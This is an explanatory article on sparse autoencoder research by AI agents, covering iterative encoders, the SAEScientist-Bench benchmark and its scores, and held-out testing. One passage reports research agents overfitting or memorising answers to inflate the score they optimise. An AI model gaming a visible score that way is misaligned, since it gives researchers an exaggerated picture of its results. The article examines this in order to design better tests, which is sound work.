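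Later tests cover encoders related to Claude's, but not its complete design. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reviews tests by Sun and colleagues, who added classical correction steps to already trained SAEs. Reconstruction improved, but probe scores for BatchTopK SAEs barely changed. In some SAEs, one version of the method increased feature splitting or the number of dead latents. Claude's SAE learned its directions and its correction step together, so these results don't rule out a benefit from its approach. According to the review, methods that also learn the directions have shown promise, but the practical benefit of iterative encoders depends on the task.

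Although the idea was new to Chanin, the commenter from the Gemini probe project said that researchers were already discussing such algorithms in 2024 and that the commenter's own team had used one. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a five-step encoder based on the same 2010 paper. It reports little difference between three and ten steps, whereas Claude's version worked best with one correction.

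### SAEScientist-Bench

In Chanin's experiment, Claude could see the score after each attempt, but agents in *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) have to judge their own progress. Each agent is given a concept, such as Portuguese text or cats, and has to find the latent that best represents it among the 131,072 in a Gemma Scope SAE. The benchmark has 20 such tasks, all on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

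The agent writes test sentences and sees which latents fire on them and how strongly. It can do this as often as it likes, but submits only one latent. The benchmark then grades that latent on texts and prompts the agent hasn't seen:

- **Rank** compares how strongly the latent fires on texts about the concept, relative to all other latents, with a reference latent that experts chose. Matching the reference scores 100.
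- **Activation** measures how well the latent separates texts about the concept from other texts, including deliberately confusing ones such as English sentences about Portuguese. It is 100 × (2 × AUROC − 1), so guessing scores 0.
- **Steering** measures how much more the model writes about the concept when researchers add the latent's direction, compared with no steering or a random direction, whichever does better. A language model rates the outputs.

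Tan and colleagues ran each of ten agents three times on every task. The table gives the reference scores and the scores for four of the agents, including the lowest-scoring one.

| | Overall | Rank | Activation | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reference | 85.6 | 100 | 98.9 | 57.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.8 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.4 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.9 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 |
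| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.3 | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 |

The best agents came close to the reference at finding latents that fire on the right texts, but their latents steered only about half as well as the reference. Some of their errors came from misreading the evidence. On the Portuguese task, Claude Opus 5 sensibly compared a sentence with its Spanish and English translations, but then submitted a latent that had fired more strongly on the English sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). On another task, it correctly rejected a supposed cat latent after finding that it fired on "Copycat killer".

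The overall score is imperfect. GPT-5.6 Sol found a Portuguese latent that separated the texts perfectly and steered slightly better than the reference, 88.8 to 85.0. But it fired more weakly, so its Rank score was 4 and its overall score was 64, compared with an overall score of 95 for the reference. Someone who wanted the model to write Portuguese would have had no reason to prefer the reference. The Steering score also doesn't penalise steering that makes the text repetitive or incoherent.

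### Held-out tests and varied benchmarks

Agents cannot use SAEScientist-Bench scores to choose what to submit, because they never see the evaluation texts and submit only once. Research agents that optimise a visible score can also be tested on data withheld until the end.

Instructions strongly affect how much agents overfit the score they optimise. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) gave Claude-based research agents access to validation data and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, that score was more than 10% better than the score on held-out data. In *Scientist World* (2026), where agents optimised one score and researchers graded them on unseen data, gains reversed on the unseen data in only 5% to 8% of runs. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), one paragraph telling agents about a held-out test stopped them from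 memorising answers. The best design from those runs later replaced a hand-built system in a working application. Automated search can therefore produce useful results, even though its own scores exaggerate them.

Held-out samples from SynthSAEBench would expose a design that scored best by luck, but not one that relied on how the benchmark's features are arranged. Detecting that kind of over-fitting requires synthetic models with different arrangements, including some that neither the agent nor the researcher used to choose the design. Even a design that passed all of these tests could fail on a language model, because every synthetic model is built on the assumption that features are linear directions.

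Testing one change properly on a language model costs as much as having an agent try many designs on synthetic data, which makes it tempting to skip the language model test. A sensible approach would be to let agents search on several synthetic models, discard designs that work on only one, and test the remaining few on a language model. The Gemini probe researchers did something similar. They started with small searches, tracked scores that AlphaEvolve wasn't optimising, and investigated when those scores lagged behind. This approach still needs a good final test, and the available tests for SAEs are still noisy.
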